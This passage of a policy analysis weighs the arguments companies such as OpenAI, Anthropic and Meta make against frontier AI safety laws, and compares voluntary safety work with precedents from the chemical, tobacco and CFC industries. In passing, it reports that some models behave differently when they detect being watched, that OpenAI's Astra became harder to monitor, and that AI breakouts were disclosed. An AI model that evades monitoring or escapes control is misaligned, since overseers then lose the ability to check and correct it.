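The most widely quoted figure for the cost of differing state laws comes from CCIA, which lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimates what the federal government would save through 2035.

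The smaller part is $39 billion saved through cheaper contracts. Wagener takes a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI and assumes, without measuring it, that uniform rules would raise adoption by 20%. Multiplying these gives 3%, which he applies to $1.3 trillion of federal spending on professional services.

The other $561 billion is tax revenue. Wagener starts from a forecast by Penn Wharton, a budget research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. On his figures, the extra GDP adds up to about $3.24 trillion over ten years, and the government collects 17.3% of it.

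However, Penn Wharton was estimating the effect of AI, not of preemption. Wagener labels the whole gain "GDP With Federal Preemption" and compares it with a baseline that includes no gain from AI. The calculation therefore assumes that AI will add nothing to the American economy for ten years unless Congress overrides state laws. Yet Wagener claims only that adoption "would likely slow significantly".

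A fairer calculation would estimate how long state laws delay adoption. In Wagener's table, the gain grows by about 0.15% of GDP each year, and GDP over the ten years totals about $373 trillion. If state laws delayed every benefit of AI by a year, the country would lose about $560 billion of GDP and the Treasury about $97 billion, roughly a sixth of the tax figure. A one-month delay would cost the Treasury about $8 billion. Wagener offers no evidence on how long the delay would be.

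Six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), he had put the total at up to $269 billion. His estimate more than doubled in those six months without any new evidence about state laws. The contract savings in the earlier paper were higher, at $65 billion, because he assumed a 25% productivity gain. The tax revenue was lower, at $204 billion, because he counted a flat $120 billion of extra GDP each year instead of letting the gain build up.

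The figure also doesn't apply to the main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act. The figure covers all state laws that single out AI, while the bill would override state rules on a few subjects for a handful of developers. Conflicting laws cost money, but this estimate doesn't measure how much.

### Too early to regulate

Nobody can yet reliably establish that a frontier model is safe. Tests go out of date quickly, and some models behave differently when they detect that someone is watching. A law that locked in a bad test could keep safety staff busy with work that no longer measures anything and give the public false confidence.

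Many people who want regulation accept that the methods for evaluating frontier AI are immature. Anthropic calls the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young" and says that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint, including its audits and severe-risk evaluations, rely on methods that nobody has developed.

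Dean Ball, a policy writer who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, is an independent sceptic who applied his objections consistently. In his newsletter *Hyperdimensional*, he criticised SB 1047 in 2024 for regulating models instead of what people do with them. A year later he was warmer about SB 53 and credited its drafters with restraint. A company whose real worry was premature technical rules might also have viewed SB 53 more favourably than SB 1047.

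The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also gave the objection some support. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that neither the break-in nor the similar breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed days later triggered SB 53's disclosure rules. Legislators had defined the reportable incidents in 2025 and left out an important kind. But they can amend the definition, and within weeks OpenAI asked them to.

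A company that says the science of evaluation is too weak for a regulator to judge a model cannot also use that science to assure customers that the model is safe. If the company forecasts very rapid progress, it also has to explain how evaluation will mature before dangerous models arrive.

OpenAI and Anthropic no longer try to explain that. Lehane wrote in September that AI agents could already do some research tasks that take skilled people several days, and that "the greater risk now is waiting too long". Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that transparency alone is no longer enough because AI is progressing so quickly. Rapid progress strengthens the case against fixed tests, which will become outdated sooner, but greatly weakens the case for having no rules.

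Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, offer a better argument for patience. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of AI's effects. If so, governments have more time to develop good evaluations than the laboratories' forecasts imply. The three researchers still want institutional reform, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A company that expects superintelligence within a few years can't consistently use their argument to postpone a law, because the argument assumes a slower timetable.

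The strength of the objection depends on the clause. SB 53 makes developers disclose and follow their own tests without prescribing any, so the immaturity of the science is a poor reason to oppose it. The objection applies more strongly to the FRONTIER Act. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Act gives a new under secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for licensing assessors. If ARI is right that the assessors will take years to establish themselves, officials will have very little experience to draw on when they write those rules.

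Anthropic's proposal has a similar weakness. It would require developers to start engaging qualified evaluators within six months of a law being enacted, although Anthropic itself says there is no mature supply of them. Anthropic does suggest that governments could begin with lighter enforcement and tighten it later.

### Competition with China and lost innovation

The strongest version of the argument about competition with China takes safety seriously. If China's government would use advanced AI against other countries, and American developers are only slightly ahead, a rule that delays them by six months could let that government get the most dangerous capabilities first without making anyone safer.

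Companies made the argument in their March 2025 submissions on the federal AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google described a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it. He argues that it could only if technological leads last, regulation slows developers down a great deal, and the extra speed adds more to security than safeguards would. He thinks all three assumptions are false.

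His main evidence about how long leads last is that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This can support either side, because a lead that shrinks so quickly is a poor reason to give up safeguards but is also easier to lose. The gap narrowed while American developers faced almost no safety regulation, so the lack of regulation didn't preserve it. Nobody knows whether strict rules would have narrowed it sooner.

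Much therefore depends on what the rules cost. Abiri argues that regulation often helps innovation, and credits environmental standards with creating the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. This overstates their role, since both companies also benefited from generous subsidies. His stronger evidence is a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, which found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness.

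On the other side, Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cites a projection that a California privacy rule on algorithms would cost businesses over half a billion dollars. Crenshaw also reports that 65% of small businesses worry about litigation and compliance costs from conflicting AI laws. The projection covers businesses that use AI in fields such as healthcare and employment, the survey measures worry, and neither concerns frontier safety.

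There is little direct evidence on the frontier laws. The audits in Illinois don't begin until 2028, so nobody has been able to measure their cost. CSIS found that the state bills that became law mirrored industry practice, which suggests the leading developers have little extra to do. The argument about China applies far better to a compulsory wait, such as the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes, than to a duty to publish a safety framework.

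If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right that adoption determines how quickly AI affects the economy, rules on how hospitals and banks use AI could do more economic harm than rules on a few laboratories. That would support part of CCIA's case against broad state laws, but not a case against SB 53.

A company that believes a few months will decide the race should guard its weights closely, support export controls on chips and avoid delaying itself. Anthropic campaigns for export controls but postponed its own pretraining by six weeks, so it evidently doesn't think six weeks would decide the race. OpenAI has largely abandoned the strong form of the argument. Lehane now writes that strong safeguards "are not a concession against innovation", and he supports shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

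Meta's practice of publishing weights fits the argument less well, because Chinese developers can download them too. Meta could answer that widely used American models spread American influence. But that is an argument for adoption abroad, which a short delay before release would harm much less.

### The danger of misused state power

Officials who can block a dangerous model can also use that power to punish a company that has displeased them. Two disputes between Anthropic and the federal government in 2026 made this a serious objection.

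One dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

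The other dispute concerned Claude Fable 5, which the government suspended in June through an export-control order. Congress designed export controls to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign users, not to judge whether an AI model is safe. LawAI, a legal research institute, appears to have had this order in mind when it criticised a "heavy-handed response" that relied on improvised and possibly unlawful powers and gave the affected company no due process. LawAI still wanted Congress to legislate on frontier AI as soon as possible.

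The Pentagon was a customer that wanted to use Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, whereas a safety regulator would impose restrictions. Anthropic's resistance to the Pentagon was therefore not opposition to safety oversight, and a company can consistently resist such a customer while supporting such a regulator.

The June order is harder to classify, because a government might suspend a model for good safety reasons. An assessor would want to know what danger officials had identified, whether they would have treated a rival's equivalent model the same way, and whether Anthropic could contest the decision. A company that objects on these grounds is criticising the procedure and may still accept the government's power to act.

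Safety oversight and political pressure overlap, because officials can use the same powers for both. The majority in the Pentagon case accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Safety laws depend on that ability, since a developer must be able to change a model or restrict its use to control the dangers. A developer that complied carefully with a safety law could therefore look to the military like an unreliable supplier.

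A company sincerely worried that a regulator will misuse its power should propose limits on that power. Anthropic does this in its June framework. One option would make the agency go to court for penalties or a ban instead of imposing them itself. Another would let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal quickly. The FRONTIER Act similarly provides for a hearing and court review of its emergency orders.

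The drawback of these limits is that a model whose dangers the outside evaluator missed could stay in use, because the agency couldn't act on its own assessment of risk. Opposing every statute would be worse, because the government took both actions against Anthropic without any federal law on frontier safety. The best counterargument is that a statute could give a hostile administration a firmer legal basis for punishing a company, and that judges may defer to officials who cite national security, as the majority in the Pentagon case arguably did. Even so, narrow powers with a quick appeal look safer than leaving officials to improvise.

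OpenAI's refusal to let the federal testing centre block a release might come from the same fear, but it would also spare the company from a veto. OpenAI could show which reason matters more to it by saying whether it would accept a block that needed a judge's approval.

### Small and open-weight developers

Some compliance costs are much the same for a small company as for a large one. Suppose an audit law costs each developer $10 million a year. That would be 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only 0.05% for one earning $20 billion. A safety rule could therefore strengthen the largest companies without anyone intending it. OpenAI made this point about start-ups in *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, the post that accompanied its 2025 letter, writing that large firms can absorb the costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

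An assessor can check this objection by reading the thresholds.

| Law or proposal | Computing operations used in training | Financial threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ | Over $100 million to train the model |
| SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | $500 million in revenue for the main duties |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue and spending thresholds |
| Anthropic's proposal | More than 10²⁵ | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

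OpenAI's worry about start-ups therefore didn't apply to the main duties in SB 53. Lehane repeated it in July 2026, when he warned that a patchwork of state laws would divert resources "especially at start-ups and small companies". This criticism is fair for laws that cover every developer, such as California's requirement to summarise training data, but weak for the frontier laws. It is stronger in Europe, where the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, whatever its developer's revenue.

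High thresholds can also exempt too many developers. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise its thresholds to keep the law focused on developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. But Anthropic notes that the computing power needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually work better. Such a threshold could cover a company with modest revenue, whose complaint about costs would have to be weighed against the danger of its model.

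Open-weight developers have a separate complaint that thresholds don't resolve. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't monitor how they use it, withdraw it or stop them from training away its safeguards. Requiring developers to do these things for a covered model amounts to banning its open release. SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down raised this problem before legislators narrowed the bill.

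Unlike a shutdown duty, a duty to test before release can be met before the developer publishes the weights. The tests would have to assume that someone will remove the safeguards, which makes them harder to pass, but publishing weights does carry that risk. Meta can therefore use the open-weight argument against a shutdown duty, but it needs another reason to reject review before release.

Lehane asks that frontier safety policy not become "open-weights policy by another name", and notes that most open models compete on cost and control rather than on frontier capability. The capability-based rules he wants would apply to open models that reached the frontier but not to the rest.

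## Whether voluntary safety work replaces regulation or prepares it

A company's voluntary safety work can affect whether legislators pass a law and what the law contains, whatever the company thinks of that law. Published frameworks and safety research might convince legislators that they can leave safety to the industry, or that a weak law is enough. They might also show legislators what a workable law looks like. The company's intentions don't determine which happens, because even a sincere safety programme can delay a law that would have done more good, while officials can copy useful rules from a framework that a company published cynically. Laws on frontier AI are too new to show much about this, so most of the evidence comes from older industries.

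### How self-regulation can forestall a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998; journal version 2000) models how firms can prevent a law by cutting pollution voluntarily. The firms first choose how much to clean up. The public sees their choice and decides whether to pay for a campaign. If it does, both sides spend money on lobbying, and the resulting law requires some clean-up beyond what the firms did voluntarily.

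Campaigning for a law is expensive, so the public will accept less clean-up than the law would bring if it can avoid the campaign. Firms can take advantage of this by cleaning up just enough that campaigning is no longer worth the cost.

In the invented example below, each unit of protection is worth 10 to the public and costs the industry 8.

| Situation | Total protection | Worth to the public | Cost of campaign | Net gain to the public |
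|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms do nothing; a campaign wins a law | 6 units | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Firms volunteer 4 units; the public campaigns anyway | 6.5 units | 65 | 26 | 39 |
| Firms volunteer 4 units; no campaign | 4 units | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Once the firms have volunteered 4 units, the public does slightly better by not campaigning (40) than by campaigning (39). The firms pay 32 instead of 48 and save their own lobbying costs. The public gets less protection than a law would have given it, but is better off than if the firms had done nothing (40 instead of 30).

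Maxwell and colleagues prove that this holds generally, on the main condition that voluntary action does not weaken the public's ability to win a stricter law. If people choose not to run a campaign that would now achieve more and cost less than before, they must prefer what they have.

The public can lose if that condition fails. Suppose the firms volunteer only 2 units but advertise them so well that legislators think the problem is nearly solved. A campaign would still cost 30 but would now raise total protection to only 4.5 units, for a net gain of 15. The public therefore does not campaign and gets 20, although it would have had 30 if the firms had done nothing.

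The model also assumes that firms can't undo their voluntary step, for example because they have built it into their factories. Maxwell and colleagues point out that a promise firms can withdraw shouldn't deter anyone from campaigning. In practice, though, campaigners may trust it and disband. If the firms then cut their 4 units to 1, the public is left with 10 until it can organise again.

A third assumption, which matters at least as much for AI, is that the people who would have paid for the campaign are the same people who suffer the pollution. This is why the money saved on the campaign counts as a gain to the public. Campaigns for AI laws depend on a fairly small number of donors and nonprofits, and most of the people a dangerous model could harm pay nothing towards them. For those people, the law would provide protection worth 60 and voluntary action provides protection worth 40, so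 they lose when voluntary action prevents the law.

Having only a handful of AI developers does not necessarily lead to more voluntary safety work. A small group may find it easier to agree on a common level of effort, and such coordination helps in the model because each firm is tempted to leave the work to the others. But Maxwell and colleagues found that the number of firms had no clear effect overall, and they cited evidence that voluntary clean-up was more common in industries not dominated by a few firms.

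Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on 17 toxic chemicals that were then unregulated. American factories cut their releases of these chemicals by 40% between 1987 and 1992. The researchers measured the threat of regulation in each state by the share of residents who belonged to two conservation groups, using a statistical method that allows for pollution affecting membership. One extra member per 1,000 residents was associated with releases about 5% below the average, relative to the value of the goods that the main polluting industries shipped.

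This supports the idea that firms do more voluntarily when a law seems likelier. It doesn't show that the cuts prevented any laws or that the public gained from them. From 1987, Congress also required factories to report their releases, and bad publicity may have caused some of the cuts. There are no comparable figures from before the reporting began.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme shows what can happen when voluntary standards carry no penalties. The industry's trade association created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. Members had to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work on reducing waste but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its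 own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled nobody for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

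The companies that joined were dirtier than others in their branch, and afterwards they improved more slowly than non-members. From 1990 the rest of the industry reduced its emissions faster than before, by about 11 percentage points a year, while members barely sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing attention to the companies outside it.

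In a stricter test that allowed for lasting differences between firms, the gap between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that members had improved "significantly slower" and left out this qualification. It is safer to conclude that there was no sign of members improving faster.

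In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the programme's effect more cleanly from differences in the kind of company that joined. Because a company decides on membership for all its plants at once, they used conditions at its other plants to predict whether it would join. In an early version of the study, members' plants did not reduce pollution per employee relative to similar plants outside the programme, and some estimates showed them emitting 7–9% more toxic air pollution per employee. Revised estimates put the increase in toxicity-weighted pollution at about 16%.

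The programme may have done better on accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 vary widely, from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, depending on the statistical method. A larger effect on accidents than on emissions is plausible, because a company has a stronger reason of its own to prevent an explosion than to reduce a legal emission. If the same holds for AI, voluntary work should do more to prevent failures that hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model weights, than harms that fall on other people.

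In 2005 the association made outside certification compulsory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on members' emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. One possible reason is that certifiers checked companies against codes that set no targets. The Illinois law could have a similar problem, because its auditors will check developers against frameworks the developers wrote themselves.

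Responsible Care does not seem to have prevented regulation. According to the trade magazine Quality Digest, 87% of the programme went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25% did by 2002, because regulation had caught up. The programme might have delayed regulation, or it might have shown regulators what to require, and these figures are consistent with either.

King and Lenox contrast the programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear utilities set up to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees had judged the institute highly successful in an earlier study. The institute covered few companies, which faced little competition, and it had the backing of the government's nuclear regulator. It twice passed its assessment to the regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case.

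Like the nuclear industry, frontier AI has few companies, and one bad accident would probably hurt them all. But AI developers are closer to the chemical companies in that they compete fiercely and no American regulator yet has routine power to shut down an unsafe model.

AI also has no equivalent of the emissions data that made all these studies possible. King and Lenox warned that an investigation like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI developers publish test results, but they choose most of the tests themselves and change them between models. Outsiders might therefore be unable to tell if AI's voluntary commitments were working as badly as Responsible Care seems to have worked on pollution.

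### Research paid for by the regulated industry

Safety research can influence laws by giving legislators evidence, so it matters whether company funding affects the results. Medicine has the best data on this. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by source of funding.

Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones would be expected to. The estimate for results on harms was too uncertain to show a difference.

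Standard checks of the studies' methods did not explain the gap. Even when trials are well run, sponsors may get better results by comparing their drug with a weak alternative or by leaving disappointing trials unpublished. An AI developer similarly chooses which dangers to test for and which results to release. The gap is an average tendency, though, and doesn't show that any particular study is wrong.

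Outsiders can correct for the bias more easily in medicine than in AI. A drug stays the same for decades, so independent researchers have time to repeat a trial. An AI company may replace a model within months, before outside researchers have finished checking its claims.

Company-funded trials have not replaced drug regulation. In the United States, the law requires manufacturers to show that a new drug is safe and effective, and they usually pay for the trials. Officials can examine the data, ask for more and refuse approval. So a legislature that distrusts company research can still require it and give someone else power over how companies use it.

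The tobacco industry used research differently. In January 1954, after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies announced in more than 400 newspapers that they would fund research into tobacco and health. The body they created, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, paid for real science, but much of it was on the biology of cancer and other subjects that did little to settle whether cigarettes caused disease.

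The historian Allan Brandt argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (2012) that the tobacco companies and their public relations advisers wanted the research mainly to sustain the impression of a scientific controversy. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had conspired to deceive the public about smoking, partly through their research council. Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco until 2009, 55 years after the companies announced the research. The research can't account for all of that delay, because lobbying and the industry's political allies also contributed.

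The comparison with AI fails on the most important point, because the tobacco companies used research to deny a danger, while AI developers have published findings that draw attention to one, as OpenAI did when it disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor. Legislators have cited such findings in support of new laws. The comparison would be closer if developers began using unfinished research as a reason to delay regulation. A call for more study before any rule is passed deserves suspicion if the company making it also controls the pace of the study.

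### DuPont and the ozone treaty

DuPont, the American chemical company, resisted regulation for years and then supported a treaty that ended one of its products. It made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed a threat to health, then argued for the next decade that the evidence fell short. It wound down its search for substitutes around 1980, when further American regulation began to look less likely.

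In September 1986 DuPont publicly backed international limits, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chief executive, Richard Heckert, turned down a request from three senators to keep the company's old promise. Less than three weeks later, after a scientific panel led by NASA reported ozone loss over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

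There are at least three explanations for the change:

- **Evidence.** DuPont had said that it would act on credible science, and its last step came within days of the panel's report. But it had already backed limits in 1986, before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica.
- **Profit.** James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), argue that limits promised to create a market for more expensive substitutes, which DuPont was well placed to sell. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that some European officials suspected American firms of having secretly developed them already.
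- **The threat of a national law.** An environmental group had sued to make the American government regulate CFCs. A rule that applied only in the United States would have hurt DuPont and spared its European rivals, whereas a treaty would bind them all.

The science made some kind of rule on CFCs likely, the risk of an American rule made a treaty more attractive, and the prospect of selling substitutes made the treaty affordable. DuPont's research on substitutes helped to prepare the law, because governments could agree to phase out CFCs more easily once they expected replacements. But the company did little of this research until a law seemed likely, slowed it when the threat of regulation receded, and picked it up again when the threat returned.

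Like the CFC industry, the AI industry has a few large producers that are each afraid to act alone. A common rule would remove that fear, and AI executives are asking for one when they say they would pause if everyone else did.

The differences are larger. CFCs made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on their models for almost everything they earn. No safer product is available to replace frontier models the way new refrigerants replaced CFCs. Governments could also count the tonnes of CFCs a factory produced, but they have no equally simple measure of how dangerous a model is.

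### Company frameworks as a template for law

The content of the state laws is the best evidence that voluntary work has prepared the way for AI regulation. Developers had been publishing safety frameworks for about two years when California made them compulsory. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, states that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments to establish a level playing field". New York and Illinois then followed California.

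The frameworks made such a law easier to write and to defend. Wiener did not have to invent a procedure, and companies that already followed one could hardly argue that following one was impossible. CSIS cites Oxford research that found the companies' frameworks also closely matched the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic went further and proposed a transparency law to legislators while they were debating the state bills.

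The companies deserve only part of the credit. CSIS traces the similarities among these texts to a small group of academics, campaigners and company staff who worked on several of them at once. The computing threshold in most of the state bills comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. If no company had published a framework, legislators might have taken more from that order and written something comparable.

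A template can also limit what a law contains. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", as the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it. New York's legislators dropped compulsory audits and a ban on releasing high-risk models from their bill, even though companies had pledged in Seoul to hold back models that posed unacceptable risks. The voluntary frameworks may have helped a law to pass and, through the example of SB 53, helped to keep later ones modest. Illinois later restored the audits, so the limit was not permanent.

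There is less evidence that voluntary work has replaced a law outright. The clearest attempt was OpenAI's request in August 2025 to satisfy California's requirements by other means, but Newsom signed SB 53 the next month. His veto of SB 1047 doesn't support the replacement theory either. In his message, as CSIS quotes it, he worried that a law covering only the largest models would give the public "a false sense of security", which is not an argument that voluntary commitments were enough.

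The federal order of June 2026 is a stronger candidate for a case where voluntary safety work replaced regulation. After Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, Kevin Hassett, a White House adviser, said officials were considering a process that would allow models to be released only once they had been "proven safe". The order that followed kept early access voluntary. Meanwhile, the federal testing centre had signed voluntary agreements with three more developers.

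Those agreements may have made a compulsory process seem less urgent, but the administration was already hostile to regulation and might have chosen a voluntary scheme even without them. The order did not settle the matter for long, since by September senators were drafting a power to block releases.

The companies' promises to pause development are the most worrying part of the record. Anthropic and OpenAI loosened theirs before any law required them to pause. In Maxwell and colleagues' model, the public's gain depends on permanence, which such promises lack. Rost notes that when Anthropic made changes to its policy in 2025 that outside observers thought weakened it, no external body could object or demand a justification. It would have been a mistake to campaign less for a legal limit because of these pledges, although there is no direct evidence that campaigners or legislators did so.

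The evidence that voluntary safety work prepares regulation is much stronger for some duties than for others. Publishing a framework and reporting incidents began as voluntary practices or proposals and are now required by law in several states. Holding back a dangerous model also began as a voluntary promise, but no state has made it a duty. Holding back a model can cost a developer far more than publishing a framework, so voluntary work has mainly prepared the rules that cost developers less.

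Relying on voluntary work is riskier in AI than it was in the chemical industry because AI develops so quickly. A safeguard that was adequate for one model may be inadequate for the next, whereas a filter on a factory chimney keeps working for years. Campaigners who accept a voluntary standard may have to reassess it every few months, and they need new information each time. A law requiring developers to report comparable test results and incidents would reduce that work, much as compulsory emissions reporting did for the conservation groups.

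## What opposition to a rule shows about a company: the competing views

People who agree about what a company has researched, promised and lobbied for can still disagree about why. Some think a company that opposes a safety law sincerely considers it a bad law. Others think the company does safety work to win trust, or wants rules only where they would hurt its rivals. Competition may also keep any one company from paying for safety when its rivals don't, and the researchers, executives and lobbyists inside a company may want different things. These last two explanations depend less on whether the company is sincere. Several of the explanations can be true of one company at once, but they lead to different expectations about what it will do, and an assessor can check those expectations against what it does.

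### Honest disagreement

A company can want safe AI and still think a particular law is a poor way to get it. Companies describe their own opposition this way, but people outside these companies defend their arguments too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator partly because so many groups would try to influence it. It argues that AI threatens the business of lawyers, schools, hospitals and media companies, and that any of them might try to use a safety regulator to protect itself.

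If a company opposes a rule out of honest disagreement, it should raise specific objections, drop them once legislators have addressed them, and change its position when the evidence changes. Anthropic comes closest to this. It leaned in favour of SB 1047 after winning amendments, and in June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* why the company had until then asked for little more than transparency.

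In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but it couldn't tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have required pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. So it backed laws that made developers disclose their tests, expecting the disclosures to guide stricter rules later. After its Mythos model showed how good AI had become at finding security flaws, Amodei called for binding rules like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, including the power to block or reverse a model's release.

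This account is coherent, but Amodei wrote it after the events. He lists New York's RAISE Act among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, although the company's policy head, Jack Clark, had criticised the original bill. Those positions are compatible, since legislators rewrote the bill. Still, Anthropic's history of its own positions deserves the same suspicion as OpenAI's.

Nobody can rule out honest disagreement as the reason a company opposes a rule. A company could oppose every safety bill for ten years and have a sincere reason each time. But that explanation should become less credible as the reasons accumulate, especially if they are hard to reconcile. In August 2024 OpenAI told California to leave frontier safety to the federal government. Seven months later it asked the federal government for relief from state bills and offered only voluntary data sharing in return. A company could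 hold both positions honestly, but together they would have left it with no binding duties from either government.

### Safetywashing

Safetywashing can mean passing off ordinary progress as safety research, and Ren and colleagues' benchmark test can help detect this. Critics also use the idea to make the political charge that research and promises win a company trust while its lobbyists protect its profits. Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge make a similar charge in a 2025 paper subtitled *How "AI Safety" is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight*.

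Two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, criticized the company's opposition to SB 1047 in an August 2024 letter. They wrote that Sam Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "now, when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it" (quoted in DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill*). They added that AI had caused no catastrophe only because nobody had yet built a truly dangerous system, and that the companies' safety processes could not have handled one.

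A company that was safetywashing would publish research and sign pledges, but resist any clause that gave an outsider the final decision. OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 partly fits this pattern, because its compulsory government evaluation could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noticed that if the evaluators missed a deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The requirement's strength would therefore also depend on whether the agency had enough staff to meet its deadlines.

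Other conduct is hard to explain as only an attempt to gain a good reputation, because the companies could have gained one with less sacrifice. OpenAI endorsed yearly audits in Illinois and disclosed that its Astra model had become harder to monitor, which gave a senator a new argument for compulsory audits. Anthropic's June proposal included fines tied to a developer's global revenue that would rise with repeated violations, according to Quartz (2026).

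Not all critics think the safety work is a sham. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) ended their letter by hoping that, with appropriate regulation, OpenAI "may yet live up to its mission statement". This suggests a more modest and more plausible charge, that the company does real safety work but exaggerates how far that work can replace outside checks.

Anyone who accuses a company of safetywashing should be able to say what would show the accusation to be false. If a critic dismisses the company's pledges as public relations and its damaging disclosures as cleverer public relations, nothing the company does could count in its favour.

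### Regulatory capture and the charge against Anthropic

Under the theory of regulatory capture, even a company's support for rules is suspect. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 version, established companies seek strict rules, such as licensing requirements, to keep newcomers out.

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, made this charge against Anthropic. Replying to a post by Clark, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory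 capture"*).

Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He said that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue under $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He argued that it would make no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups, because tens of thousands of them used its models. He preferred a national standard, but said Anthropic had backed a state law because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that Hoffman, an investor, had also defended the company.

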